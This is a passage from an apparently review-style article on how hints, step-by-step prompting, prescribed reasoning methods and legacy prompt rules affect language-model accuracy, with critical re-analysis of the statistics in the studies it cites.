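The hint about checking candidate functions shows hidden expert bias, because its author skipped a step that felt too obvious to write down. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes the same habit in full solutions. Experts write for human readers, who can fill in small gaps, so a geometry solution may rely on an angle being acute without proving it. Training a model to imitate such solutions directly makes its reasoning much worse. Mendes and colleagues got better results by first having the model expand each solution into detailed steps of its own.

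Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, also point to the order of the steps. People usually write up a solution after they have found it, so conclusions can come before the reasoning that led to them. The team asked experienced competition solvers to write 50 solutions and document their thinking in great detail. The team then trained Qwen2.5-32B on these solutions and tested it on 256 new problems.

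| Training material (50 solutions each) | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 2,679 | 5.5% |
| Human, with phases such as "But wait..." | 2,840 | 5.0% |
| Human, with simple special cases added | 3,088 | 3.9% |
| Human, fourth version | 3,171 | 4.5% |
| Written by a reasoning model | 3,444 | 19.3% |

The human solutions were almost as long as the model's, so brevity can't explain most of the difference. Three rounds of revision didn't help, even though the volunteers were trying to show how they had explored the problem. Omitted steps therefore explain only part of why the human solutions worked less well, and Du and colleagues could not identify the rest.

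Both studies concern training, in which a model learns to reproduce the text. A hint leaves the model to write the steps itself, which may explain why human strategies helped in prompts even though human solutions did so badly as training material. The extraction step could also have removed some of the bias, since a model was instructed to turn each solution into "concrete, actionable" advice. Because no mathematician wrote the hints that Liang and colleagues tested, their results show that ideas from human solutions can help, but not how well a prompt in an expert's own words would work.

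### Which hints help in which subjects

Liang and colleagues compared human and model hints by subject with Qwen3-14B. Human hints helped most in geometry and combinatorics, where model hints helped less and sometimes lowered accuracy. In algebra and number theory, both kinds gave modest gains, and the difference between them was smaller.

The remaining errors suggest why. Human hints mainly reduced structural failures, in which the model misses a way to split up the problem or an *invariant* (a quantity that stays the same as other things change). Model hints were better at reducing algebra mistakes. A small model may be able to do every calculation in a geometry problem but not identify which ones to do.

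In another test, the team grouped the hints by style instead of source. Structural hints, which suggest a way of looking at the problem, worked better for geometry and for problems that depend on an invariant. Procedural hints, which name explicit operations, worked better for counting, remainders and breaking up algebraic expressions.

Human solutions also contain procedures, which may explain why human hints helped so much in combinatorics, a field largely about counting. For the problem about powers of 2, another hint from a human solution was to compute f(n) by adding up f(n − 1), f(n − 2), f(n − 4) and so on. Starting from f(0) = 1, this gives 1, 2, 3, 6, 10, 18 and 31 for n = 1 to 7, with odd values at n = 1, 3 and 7. A model can follow that instruction mechanically until the pattern appears. A hint's usefulness seems to depend more on whether it supplies what the model lacks on a given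 problem than on who wrote the solution it came from.

### Choosing hints by their record

If usefulness depends on the model, a system can choose hints by how well they have worked for that model before. Liang and colleagues call their version *selective strategy retrieval*. For each new problem, it gathers candidates in three ways:

1. It finds the two standard strategies that best match the problem and collects hints of those types.
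2. It finds the five most similar problems in its collection and takes hints that led the model to correct answers there.
3. If these produce too few candidates, it adds hints whose meaning is close to the problem's.

A small statistical model, trained on the outcomes of earlier attempts, then estimates each candidate hint's executability. The few hints with the highest estimates go into the prompt, and the language model stays unchanged.

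The team tested three small reasoning models on a held-out part of HM-ReasoningBench, on AIME 2025, and on MathArena Apex, a set of problems that even strong models rarely solve. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The worked example was a solved problem similar in meaning to the new one.

| Model and test | Direct solving | One worked example | Human hints | Model hints | Selected hints |
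|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HM-ReasoningBench | 63.80 | 64.20 | 66.00 | 65.40 | 68.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.33 | 68.00 | 70.67 | 69.33 | 74.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, Apex | 8.16 | 8.16 | 8.57 | 8.98 | 13.06 |
| Qwen3-14B, HM-ReasoningBench | 67.40 | 67.60 | 69.40 | 68.20 | 70.20 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 70.66 | 70.33 | 72.67 | 72.00 | 74.67 |
| Qwen3-14B, Apex | 11.02 | 11.43 | 13.47 | 12.65 | 14.69 |
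| R1-Distill-7B, HM-ReasoningBench | 49.20 | 49.80 | 51.00 | 50.80 | 52.40 |
| R1-Distill-7B, AIME 2025 | 42.00 | 48.00 | 51.33 | 52.00 | 53.13 |
| R1-Distill-7B, Apex | 4.08 | 4.90 | 6.53 | 6.12 | 7.75 |

Human hints improved on direct solving in every comparison. The average gain was 2.9 percentage points for human hints, 2.4 for model hints and 5.0 for selected hints. With Qwen3-8B on AIME, human hints raised accuracy from 67.33% to 70.67%, and selected hints raised it to 74.00%. A full worked example added less than a point for both Qwen models on every test. Liang and colleagues found that more examples didn't help and sometimes did harm.

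How the hints were chosen mattered a good deal. The team also tried BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, but these hints brought no gain on AIME. Two problems can both mention a circle, a triangle and a midpoint and still need different methods. However, *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026) describes a similar system that uses BM25 by default for mathematics, which its developers chose based on their own comparisons. Its prompt also tells the model to ignore irrelevant advice, which may make a poor match less harmful.

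Liang and colleagues then removed each of the three sources of candidates in turn. Without the hints that had worked on similar problems, Qwen3-8B scored 67.33% on AIME and 63.60% on HM-ReasoningBench, almost the same as with no hints. Qwen3-14B scored about 2 points lower than with direct solving on both tests. The remaining hints matched the problem in type or meaning, but that was not enough to make them useful for these models on these two tests.

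An alternative to giving hints is *self-consistency*, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. With eight attempts, Qwen3-8B scored 72.00% on AIME and 66.40% on HM-ReasoningBench, higher than with human hints but lower than with selected hints. A small version of Tree of Thoughts, which searches through partial solutions, beat selected hints in three of the nine rows of results. It took 27.8 seconds per problem, compared with 8.1 for selected hints and 7.2 for direct solving. The models' output was also about 13% shorter with selected hints than with direct solving.

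### How much thirty problems can show

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so five runs make 150 attempts. Qwen3-8B solved 101 of them without hints, 104 with model hints, 106 with human hints and 111 with selected hints. It solved two more attempts with human hints than with model hints, and five more than without hints. A single problem could account for that gain of five if the model solved it in every run with human hints and in none without them.

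Results on so few problems also change from run to run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model, with the most variation on small tests such as AIME. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 5 × √(2/5), or about 3.2 points. Human hints raised Qwen3-8B's score by 3.3 points, about one standard error, and selected hints raised it by 6.7, about two. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also reports variation on AIME 2025, where single runs of OpenAI's o3-mini scored from 70% to 100%.

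The larger benchmark is inconclusive. Human hints raised Qwen3-8B's score 2.2 points above direct solving, and selected hints raised it 4.8 points above. All of the benchmark's scores are multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 answers per score, so these gains would be 11 and 24 more correct answers. If the 500 answers were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 3 points. Checking which individual answers changed would give a sharper test, but this can't be done from the averages.

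The better evidence that hints help is that both kinds beat direct solving in all nine rows, which would be unlikely if they had no effect. The evidence that human hints are better than model hints is much weaker. Human hints lead in seven of the nine rows, and their average lead across all nine is half a point. If the two kinds were equally good, human hints would still lead in at least seven rows about 9% of the time.

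The largest gains came from R1-Distill-7B on AIME, but they may have little to do with strategy. A single worked example raised its score by 6 points, far more than in any other case, so its direct-solving score may have been unusually low. The figures also appear to contain errors. The model's 53.13% with selected hints would mean 79.7 correct answers out of 150, and the largest AIME gain is 13 points in the paper's abstract but 11.1 in the table.

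To check whether the models used the hints, Liang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read solutions to 100 problems from each model. Correct solutions were much more likely than incorrect ones to correctly apply at least one of the suggested strategies. That would be true even if the hints had no influence, because a correct solution to a geometry problem will often use the properties of circles anyway. The team did not report how often the models used the same strategies without being given them.

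### Stronger models

All three models in the accuracy tests are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all the problems are mathematical. An appendix extends part of the analysis to two larger OpenAI models. The gap between how common a strategy is and how executable it is averaged 0.186 for GPT-4.1 and 0.173 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.238 for R1-Distill-7B. Functional equations, like the third problem in the earlier table, had one of the largest gaps for every model reported, including 0.31 for Qwen3-8B and 0.24 for GPT-5.1.

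Executability also transferred fairly well between models. The rank correlation between two models' scores for the same strategies averaged 0.84 within a family and 0.76 between families. There were exceptions, such as looking for geometric invariants, which scored 0.72 for the GPT models and 0.58 for the Qwen models. But the appendix does not give the GPT models' accuracy with and without hints, so we can't tell from it whether human strategies still help them.

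Results from a related method suggest that the benefit shrinks as models get stronger. *Scaffolding, Not Stronger Reasoning* tested short strategy cards drawn from earlier solutions to mathematics problems. The cards raised accuracy by 10.4 points for GPT-4o mini, 4.2 for GPT-5.4 and only 0.6 for GPT-5.5. When the researchers removed cards that came from the test problems, the gains disappeared, and GPT-5.5 scored 2.6 points lower than with direct solving. Many of its failures involved cards that only partly applied and led it to adopt the wrong convention or consider the wrong limiting case. A weaker model may still benefit despite the same risk of being misled, because the cards can supply a method it would not have found.

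Specialized training can also make guidance less useful. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) asked models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reasoning hints in ordinary English helped general-purpose models but could lower the success of models trained specifically to write proofs. These models may have learned their own way of working, which the hints disrupt.

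The newest models can still gain from human hints that contain information they lack. When *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed the authors' hints from about 40 puzzles, accuracy fell by 10.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 15.0 for Claude Opus 5.5. Those hints were clues to particular answers, whereas a general strategy usually names a method that a strong model has already learned. Such a strategy can help only if the model would not otherwise use that method.

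## Prescribed reasoning methods on tasks they do not suit

Many strategy prompts prescribe a single method for every task, whereas a system that stores mathematics hints can choose a different one for each problem. Prescribing a single method can lower accuracy even when the method is sound and the model follows it. The method may discard information, add steps where the model can make mistakes, or replace an approach that the model already used more successfully.

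### Telling a model which method to use

In one puzzle, each of three people either always tells the truth or always lies. A says that if C is truthful, B is a liar. B says that A is truthful if and only if C is a liar. C says that A is truthful.

One way to solve it is *supposition following*, which means assuming something and looking for a contradiction. Suppose A is a liar. Then C's statement is false, so C is a liar too. But A only said what follows if C is truthful, and in logic such a claim counts as true when C is a liar. A liar can't make a true statement, so A must be truthful. That makes C truthful and B a liar.

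Another way is *chain construction*, in which each deduction leads to the next. C's statement means that A and C are the same type. B claims they are different types, so B is a liar. This makes A's statement true, so A and C are both truthful.

Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, tested whether a prompt could make a model use a particular method, and whether that helped. Besides these two methods, they tried a *compound* method, which keeps combining intermediate conclusions, and *concatenation*, which merges several statements into one. They specified each method in three ways:

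1. a definition of the method
2. the definition and a template with blanks, beginning "Assuming we have a _"
3. the definition and a list of abstract steps

The steps for chain construction were to identify the logical relationships in each statement, deduce what they imply, and join the results into a chain that ends in the answer. After reading a few outputs of each kind, the team judged the third version best and used it from then on.

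To measure compliance, the researchers read 100 answers for each prompt and recorded which methods appeared. The table compares answers to a prompt that named the method with answers to one that named none.

| Method | Phi-4, method named | Phi-4, none named | R1-Distill-7B, method named | R1-Distill-7B, none named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 99% | 88% | 81% | 64% |
| Chain construction | 61% | 12% | 53% | 11% |
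| Compound | 81% | 12% | 78% | 34% |
| Concatenation | 55% | 17% | 32% | 2% |

Both models favoured supposition following when no method was prescribed, and the prompts often got them to use another. But R1-Distill-7B used concatenation in only a third of the answers where the prompt required it. The criteria were also loose, since an answer counted as compound if it reached any intermediate conclusion before the final one, as most worked solutions do.

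The accuracy results come from 2,400 truth-teller puzzles (TruthQuest) and 1,000 puzzles that involve matching people, pets and other attributes to houses in a row (ZebraLogic).

| Puzzles and model | No method named | Supposition following | Chain construction | Compound | Concatenation | At least one of the four methods correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthQuest, Phi-4 | 47.2% | 45.1% | 49.0% | 47.1% | 47.4% | 82.9% |
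| TruthQuest, R1-Distill-7B | 63.4% | 62.7% | 62.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% | 90.1% |
| ZebraLogic, Phi-4 | 27.3% | 26.6% | 25.1% | 27.0% | 25.2% | 37.7% |
| ZebraLogic, Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 31.3% | 32.0% | 31.0% | 31.9% | 36.4% |

No method changed average accuracy by more than 2.2 points, and chance could produce differences of that size. For Phi-4 on ZebraLogic, however, the effect depended on puzzle size. Chain construction raised accuracy from 58.6% to 65.3% on the smaller puzzles but lowered it from 15.1% to 9.4% on the larger ones, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The other three methods also helped on small puzzles and hurt on large ones.

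Chain construction and concatenation did the most harm on the large puzzles, possibly because neither method tells the model to try a possibility and backtrack if it fails. The clues in a small puzzle usually fix one fact after another, but in a large puzzle a solver can run out of deductions it can be sure of and have to test a guess. Qwen3-8B did not show this pattern, so the explanation needs testing on more models.

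### What the right choice would gain

The last column of the accuracy table counts a puzzle as solved if any of the four method prompts led to the right answer. This is the score an ideal selector would get by choosing the best prompt for each puzzle. For Phi-4 on TruthQuest, it is 33.9 points higher than the score of the best single prompt. The gain is 26.7 points for R1-Distill-7B, and 10.4 and 4.4 points for the two models on ZebraLogic. Zhang and colleagues give the potential gain as up to 40 points, which is more than any of these figures.

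They take the gap as evidence that different puzzles suit different methods. But the models generated text partly at random, so four attempts with the *same* prompt would also solve more puzzles than one. If each of Phi-4's attempts had an independent 47% chance of success on every puzzle, at least one of four would succeed 92% of the time (1 − 0.53⁴ ≈ 0.92), which is higher than the 82.9% in the table. Puzzles vary in difficulty, so the true figure for repeated attempts would be lower than 92%, but only running one prompt four times could show how much of the gap comes from the methods.

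The same doubt applies to the team's attempts to combine the four answers. The best of several selection methods raised accuracy on TruthQuest to 57.3% for Phi-4 and 74.1% for R1-Distill-7B. But voting among repeated answers to a single prompt often raises accuracy too, as self-consistency did in competition mathematics.

### Where step-by-step prompting helps

All four named methods ask for reasoning in steps, so they differ less from each other than from direct solving. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct solving, giving 1,218 comparisons in total. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On other tasks, the average score rose only from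 56.1 to 56.8.

The team then ran its own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, none newer than 2024. Step-by-step prompting raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. It made little or no difference on most tests of commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

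To find out what the steps contribute, Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In one of their problems, Courtney counted 48 people, which overstates the number by 20%. The plan is the equation 1.2 × n = 48, and carrying it out gives n = 40. Models wrote their plans as short computer programs or logical formulas. Then the model gave the answer at once, the model worked through the plan in steps, or ordinary software ran the plan.

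Most of the gain came from working through the plan in steps, with little from having the plan itself. In most cases, software worked through the plan better than the model did. Written steps seem to help mainly because they hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to track internally. Some questions involve no intermediate results. An example from a commonsense test is where on a river an upright cup would catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and finding it requires no calculation.

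Outside mathematics and logic, gains from step-by-step prompting were small on average, but 59 of 182 comparisons on knowledge, commonsense and similar tests showed a statistically significant improvement under a strict threshold. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor, where mathematics explains most of the effect. Several others were on StrategyQA and a set of murder mysteries, whose questions were designed to need more than one step. An average near zero can also include tasks on which step-by-step prompting lowers performance.

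### Tasks where thinking aloud hurts people

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychology to look for tasks where step-by-step prompting might hurt performance. The researchers chose six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words, made many more examples of each, and tested models from 2024 with and without step-by-step prompting.

| Task | Why words can hurt people | Effect on models |
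|---|---|---|
| Recognize letter strings that follow hidden rules | People learn patterns they can't describe | Seven of eight models did worse, by up to 23.1 points |
| Match two pictures of one face | A description interferes with visual memory | All six did worse, by 2.0 to 14.4 points |
| Learn labels that have exceptions | People look for a general rule | All three needed more than twice as many rounds |
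| Spot a contradiction | Explaining it away makes it harder to see | Mixed, with very large gains for GPT-4o |
| Judge how far to fill a glass so that it spills at a given tilt | Imagining the movement works better | No significant change in five models |
| Choose the best of four apartments | There are too many facts to remember | Mostly better |

In the first task, a model saw 15 strings generated by a small set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed the same rules. Invalid strings differed from valid ones by one letter, and guessing would score 50%. Across 4,400 questions, GPT-4o scored 87.5% when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first.

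A failed answer by GPT-4o shows how this can happen. The model first stated that all the example strings had seven letters, although they included FDXDC and DGUMQR, which have five and six. It then rejected the new string, DGBDQC, because it had six letters, but the correct answer was yes. Reasoning in words led the model to apply one explicit, false rule instead of the overall sense of similarity between strings that it could use when answering directly.

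Liu and colleagues found that the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on 440 of these questions, 36.3 points below GPT-4o answering immediately (94.0%). They compared it with GPT-4o because they could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning, so part of the gap could come from differences between the two models. But GPT-4o's own score on the same 440 questions fell by more than 31 points, to 62.5%, when it reasoned first. Tree of Thoughts raised this only slightly, to 64.6%.

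In the face task, describing a face in words discards the details needed to match it. All the faces in a question matched the same description in seven respects, including age group, eye colour and hair length, so a model that described the first face and then looked for a match could not use its description to tell the candidates apart. Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3 Opus's from 44.0% to 29.6%.

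In the third task, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups, receiving feedback after each guess and going through the list up to 15 times. One feature predicted the group for eight of the ten vehicles. The licence plate identified each vehicle, so a model could remember the correct answers. GPT-4o took an average of 2.9 rounds to get all ten right when answering directly and 12.5 with step-by-step prompting. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score that the one feature alone would give. When Liu and colleagues used a more specific strategy prompt that told the model to match licence plates, reasoning did as well as answering directly, so the trouble was the kind of reasoning the model used by default.

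Reasoning affected models differently from people on tasks where their abilities differ. The participants in the contradiction study had no training in logic, whereas models are trained on a great deal of text about it. With reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of statements rose from 53.2% to 93.9%, although Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. In the glass-tilting task, people do better when they imagine the movement. Models probably have no such ability that reasoning in words could disrupt, and they scored between 31% and 42% with or without it. In the apartment task, people saw each fact for four seconds, but the models could reread all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points from reasoning, while Llama 3.1 70B did far worse with it, mostly because it often failed to give an answer.

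The prediction held in three of six tasks, which is a modest record, but Liu and colleagues argue that using psychology to find harmful cases is much more efficient than searching at random. They drew 100,000 random samples from Sprague and colleagues' results, each with as many comparisons as their own study, and none had as large an average drop. This test treats their 50 comparisons as independent, although they come from only six tasks. It is stronger evidence that they found tasks with unusually large drops than that the parallel with humans will help find more.

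### Step-by-step prompts for models that already reason

A step-by-step prompt should have less effect on a model that writes out its reasoning anyway. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this on 198 GPQA questions, asking each one 25 times per prompt. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly without explanation.

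Among models without built-in reasoning, the average gain ranged from 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini (not statistically significant) to 13.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models often reasoned briefly when the researchers gave them no instruction. Much of the measured gain therefore reflects the harm of forbidding reasoning, and adding the sentence to an ordinary question should produce a smaller gain.

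The accuracy of reasoning models changed little, rising by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini and falling by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while answers took 20% to 80% longer. Similarly, in the law school test, detailed instructions to examine and eliminate each option barely changed the scores of the best models.

Asking for steps also made some models less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average accuracy rose, but the share of questions it got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 points. That share fell by 13.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even rare mistakes can lower this share a lot, because a question doesn't count if the model gets it wrong once. Each additional step gives the model another chance to make a mistake on a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

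### An algorithm for sliding tiles

A reasoning model may still benefit from a method made for the task. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The models attempted the same 50 puzzles, without access to code, under three prompts. One contained only the rules and the answer format. Another added three worked examples that showed the board after every move. The third showed the same three examples solved by a search algorithm.

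The algorithm scores a position *s* as

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g is the number of moves so far and h is the total distance of the tiles from their goals, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. In the first example, tiles 8, 5 and 6 are each one step from their goals, so h = 3. Moving the 8 into the gap puts it in place and reduces h to 2, whereas either of the other legal moves raises h to 4. The example therefore moves the 8, then the 5 and the 6.

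GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles (4) with the rules alone, 22% with the ordinary worked examples and 30% (15) with the algorithm. The increase from 4 to 15 is unlikely to be chance. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the same prompts degraded GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this conclusion rests on differences of very few puzzles. Gemini solved 1 puzzle with the rules alone and none with the other prompts. GPT-5-mini solved 4 with the rules alone and at least 1 with each of the other prompts, so it lost at most 3.

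GPT-5-mini declined to solve the puzzle or asked for clarification much more often when the prompt contained a method, which is better evidence of an effect on this model. The method seems to have replaced default behavior that at least produced an attempt. Schepanowski and Ling suggest that complex prompts confuse some models.

The examples in the algorithm prompt contain two wrong distances and list a move that the rules forbid, much like the errors that researchers found in older hand-written examples. In all three examples, every move brings a tile closer to its goal, but most 8-puzzles require moving some tiles away first. GPT-5-Thinking still did best with this prompt, perhaps because it could use the general idea of scoring positions without copying the examples.

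Another procedure, which Schepanowski and Ling intended to help the models, reduced every model's score to zero. A program listed the legal moves, the model replied with one number, and the program updated the board and asked again. GPT-5-Thinking kept returning to earlier positions on every puzzle. The researchers interpret this as a failure to plan even when the model doesn't have to work out which moves are legal. But each request showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so the model lacked much of the information that planning requires. It could not see which earlier positions it had visited or any plan it had made, and it had to reply without explanation.

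### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reasoning helps with it. The hardest benchmark, HiToM, has stories in which people move objects and deceive each other, followed by questions about what one person thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of emotions, beliefs and intentions. The experiments mostly compare thinking modes and amounts of thinking, so they are indirect evidence about prompts. The table gives accuracy without and then with built-in reasoning.

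| Benchmark | GPT-4o / o3 | DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | Qwen3-8B, off / on | Qwen3-32B, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 60.7% / 74.7% | 69.4% / 54.9% | 55.8% / 48.1% | 58.6% / 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 82.2% / 81.7% | 78.2% / 74.9% | 70.5% / 64.8% | 73.2% / 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 79.7% / 81.8% | 76.3% / 80.1% | 67.4% / 72.9% | 75.4% / 77.5% |

Reasoning helped every pair on ToMBench but none on ToMATO. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning leads models to abandon correct initial answers, because social questions offer few intermediate results to check.

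Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation, which is the limit on response length. Wherever possible, they limited each response to 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM peaked at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so many of them may be responses cut off before giving an answer. This would also explain why stopping Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%. If the limit also covered o3's hidden reasoning, more effort would have led to more unfinished answers.

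Models without built-in reasoning did better when told to reason step by step. On HiToM, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B from 52.5% to 64.7%. Both models started from lower scores than they had in the main comparison, so their gains over their usual behaviour were smaller, about 3 and 6 points respectively.

Gong and colleagues noticed that reasoning models searched the story for reasons to pick one of the listed answers instead of working out the answer first. Removing the options raised DeepSeek-R1's score on HiToM from 54.9% to 69.1%. They therefore designed their own procedure, in which models reason without seeing the options and then match their conclusion to the list.

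This procedure helped on HiToM but not on the other two benchmarks. A HiToM question has one answer in the story, such as the container that holds a pumpkin, so hiding the options removes a distraction. One ToMBench question is why a child smiles at another while they watch others play, which could have many reasonable explanations. The model needs to see the options for this kind of question, because otherwise it may settle on an explanation that isn't among them.

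### Prescribing the amount of reasoning

A prompt can also set how long a model should reason. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy typically rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then declines. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that every step adds some risk of error, depending on the step's difficulty. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes this explanation but proposes instead that the limit is how much the model can attend to at once.

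In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) tested whether the peak depends on the type of question. More steps do no harm on a question with a definite answer, such as 47 times 83. But if the question has no definite answer, such as how to allocate one ventilator between two patients, after a few steps a model may only add considerations whose weight it can't judge. Bogdan registered this prediction in advance, then asked seven models 45 questions, allowing them no reasoning, about 3, 7 or 15 steps, or unlimited steps.

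Longer reasoning lowered scores on questions without settled answers by an estimated 17.3 points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5), but there was no similar drop on comparable questions with definite answers. The effect was clearest in capable mid-sized models, uncertain in the two leading models, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Because "accuracy" on a question with no settled answer depends heavily on the scoring rules, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

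Extra reasoning can also change what a model does. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that directs search and coding tools. With explicit thinking, the model sometimes did a calculation in its own reasoning and got it wrong, whereas without thinking it passed the problem to the code tool and succeeded. In another case, it reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and never searched for it. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, where a literal first reading is often wrong, but led models to abandon correct first answers on some trick questions.

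Recent models still differ in how reasoning affects their performance on the same task. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on letters, thinking mode made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognizing palindromes and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on the four easiest tasks. DeepSeek-R1-32B, which always reasons, scored above 99% on two of the tasks.

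## Rules written for older models and given to newer ones

A strategy prompt can also stop working when the model changes, even if the task stays the same. People often add a rule to prevent a mistake they have seen a model make. If a later model doesn't make that mistake, the rule is no longer needed, but the model still has to follow it. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tested this by giving the same rules to three OpenAI models of increasing ability.

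### The same rules on three models

Khan based the rules on mistakes that weaker models had made in preliminary tests, such as bringing in irrelevant knowledge or making assumptions that the problem didn't justify. The prompt, called "Sculpting", tells the model that it is a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" and gives it four rules:

1. Use only the numbers and relationships in the problem.
2. Don't use common sense or knowledge of the world that the problem doesn't supply. If it mentions cookies, the model knows only that they are countable, not that they are edible.
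3. Break the calculation into steps and show all the arithmetic.
4. Give the answer after the words "Final Answer:".

Khan compared this prompt with direct solving and with a version of "Let's think step by step" on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. All three models answered a sample of 100 problems, and GPT-5 then answered 1,317 of the 1,319 test problems.

| Model | Problems | Direct solving | Step by step | Rules |
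|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Khan calls this pattern the "Prompting Inversion" because GPT-4o did better with the rules than with the step-by-step prompt, while GPT-5 did worse. The GPT-5 result is much better supported than the GPT-4o result. GPT-5 solved 1,238 problems with the rules and 1,269 with the step-by-step prompt, and two equally good prompts would produce a gap that large only about one time in 200. GPT-4o solved four more problems out of 100 with the rules. Even if the rules corrected four answers and spoiled none, two equally good prompts would produce a split that uneven about one time in eight.

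Compared with direct solving, the rules raised GPT-4o's score by 9 points, which is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5 solved exactly as many problems with the rules as with the bare question, but the shorter step-by-step prompt raised its score by 2.4 points. Since the rules also ask for steps, the rest of their text seems to have cancelled that gain.

Scoring probably doesn't explain the loss. The scoring program looked first for the words "Final Answer:", which only the rules required, and then for a boxed answer. If it found neither, it took the last number in the response, so it would read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. This order favours the rules and may account for some of their lead on the older models.

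The study is also limited to one benchmark, and each model answered each problem only once per prompt. It identifies the newest model as a GPT-5 preview dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear exactly which model Khan tested.

### What the rules prevented and what they caused

GPT-5 made one of its errors with the rules on a problem about the ages of three phones. Suzy's iPhone is 1 year old, Ben's is "two times older" than Suzy's, and Brandon's is "four times older" than Ben's. In everyday English, Ben's is 2 years old and Brandon's is 8. GPT-5 gave the expected answer, 8, with the step-by-step prompt. With the rules, it took "two times older" to mean the age of Suzy's phone plus twice that age, which makes Ben's phone 3 years old. It then apparently went back to the everyday meaning for Brandon's phone, since it answered 12 (4 × 3) rather than the 15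 that a consistently literal reading gives.

Knowing what people mean by "two times older" takes common sense, which the second rule forbids. In another problem, a $40 shirt is 25% off, with a further 10% off the sale price. GPT-5 calculated the sale price of $30 and stopped there, on the grounds that the problem had not given that price as a number.

The rules did help GPT-4o with a problem about a party. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't show up. She has invited 16 people, so she needs 12 bags, which cost $24 at $2 each. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and arrived at 9 bags and $18. With the rules, it took "per invited guest" literally and got the right answer.

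Khan read and classified all the errors on the 100-problem sample. The table groups the categories by whether the rules were meant to prevent the error or seem to have caused it.

| Type of error | GPT-4o, step by step | GPT-4o, rules | GPT-5, step by step | GPT-5, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread problem or irrelevant knowledge | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading too literal or too restricted | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
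| Other | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Khan concludes that the rules once helped but now get in the way because GPT-5 understands language so well. A simpler explanation fits the counts. The rules caused about as many errors on GPT-4o as on GPT-5, but GPT-4o made five errors of the kind they were meant to prevent, and GPT-5 made none. Such rules are worth having only while they prevent more errors than they cause.

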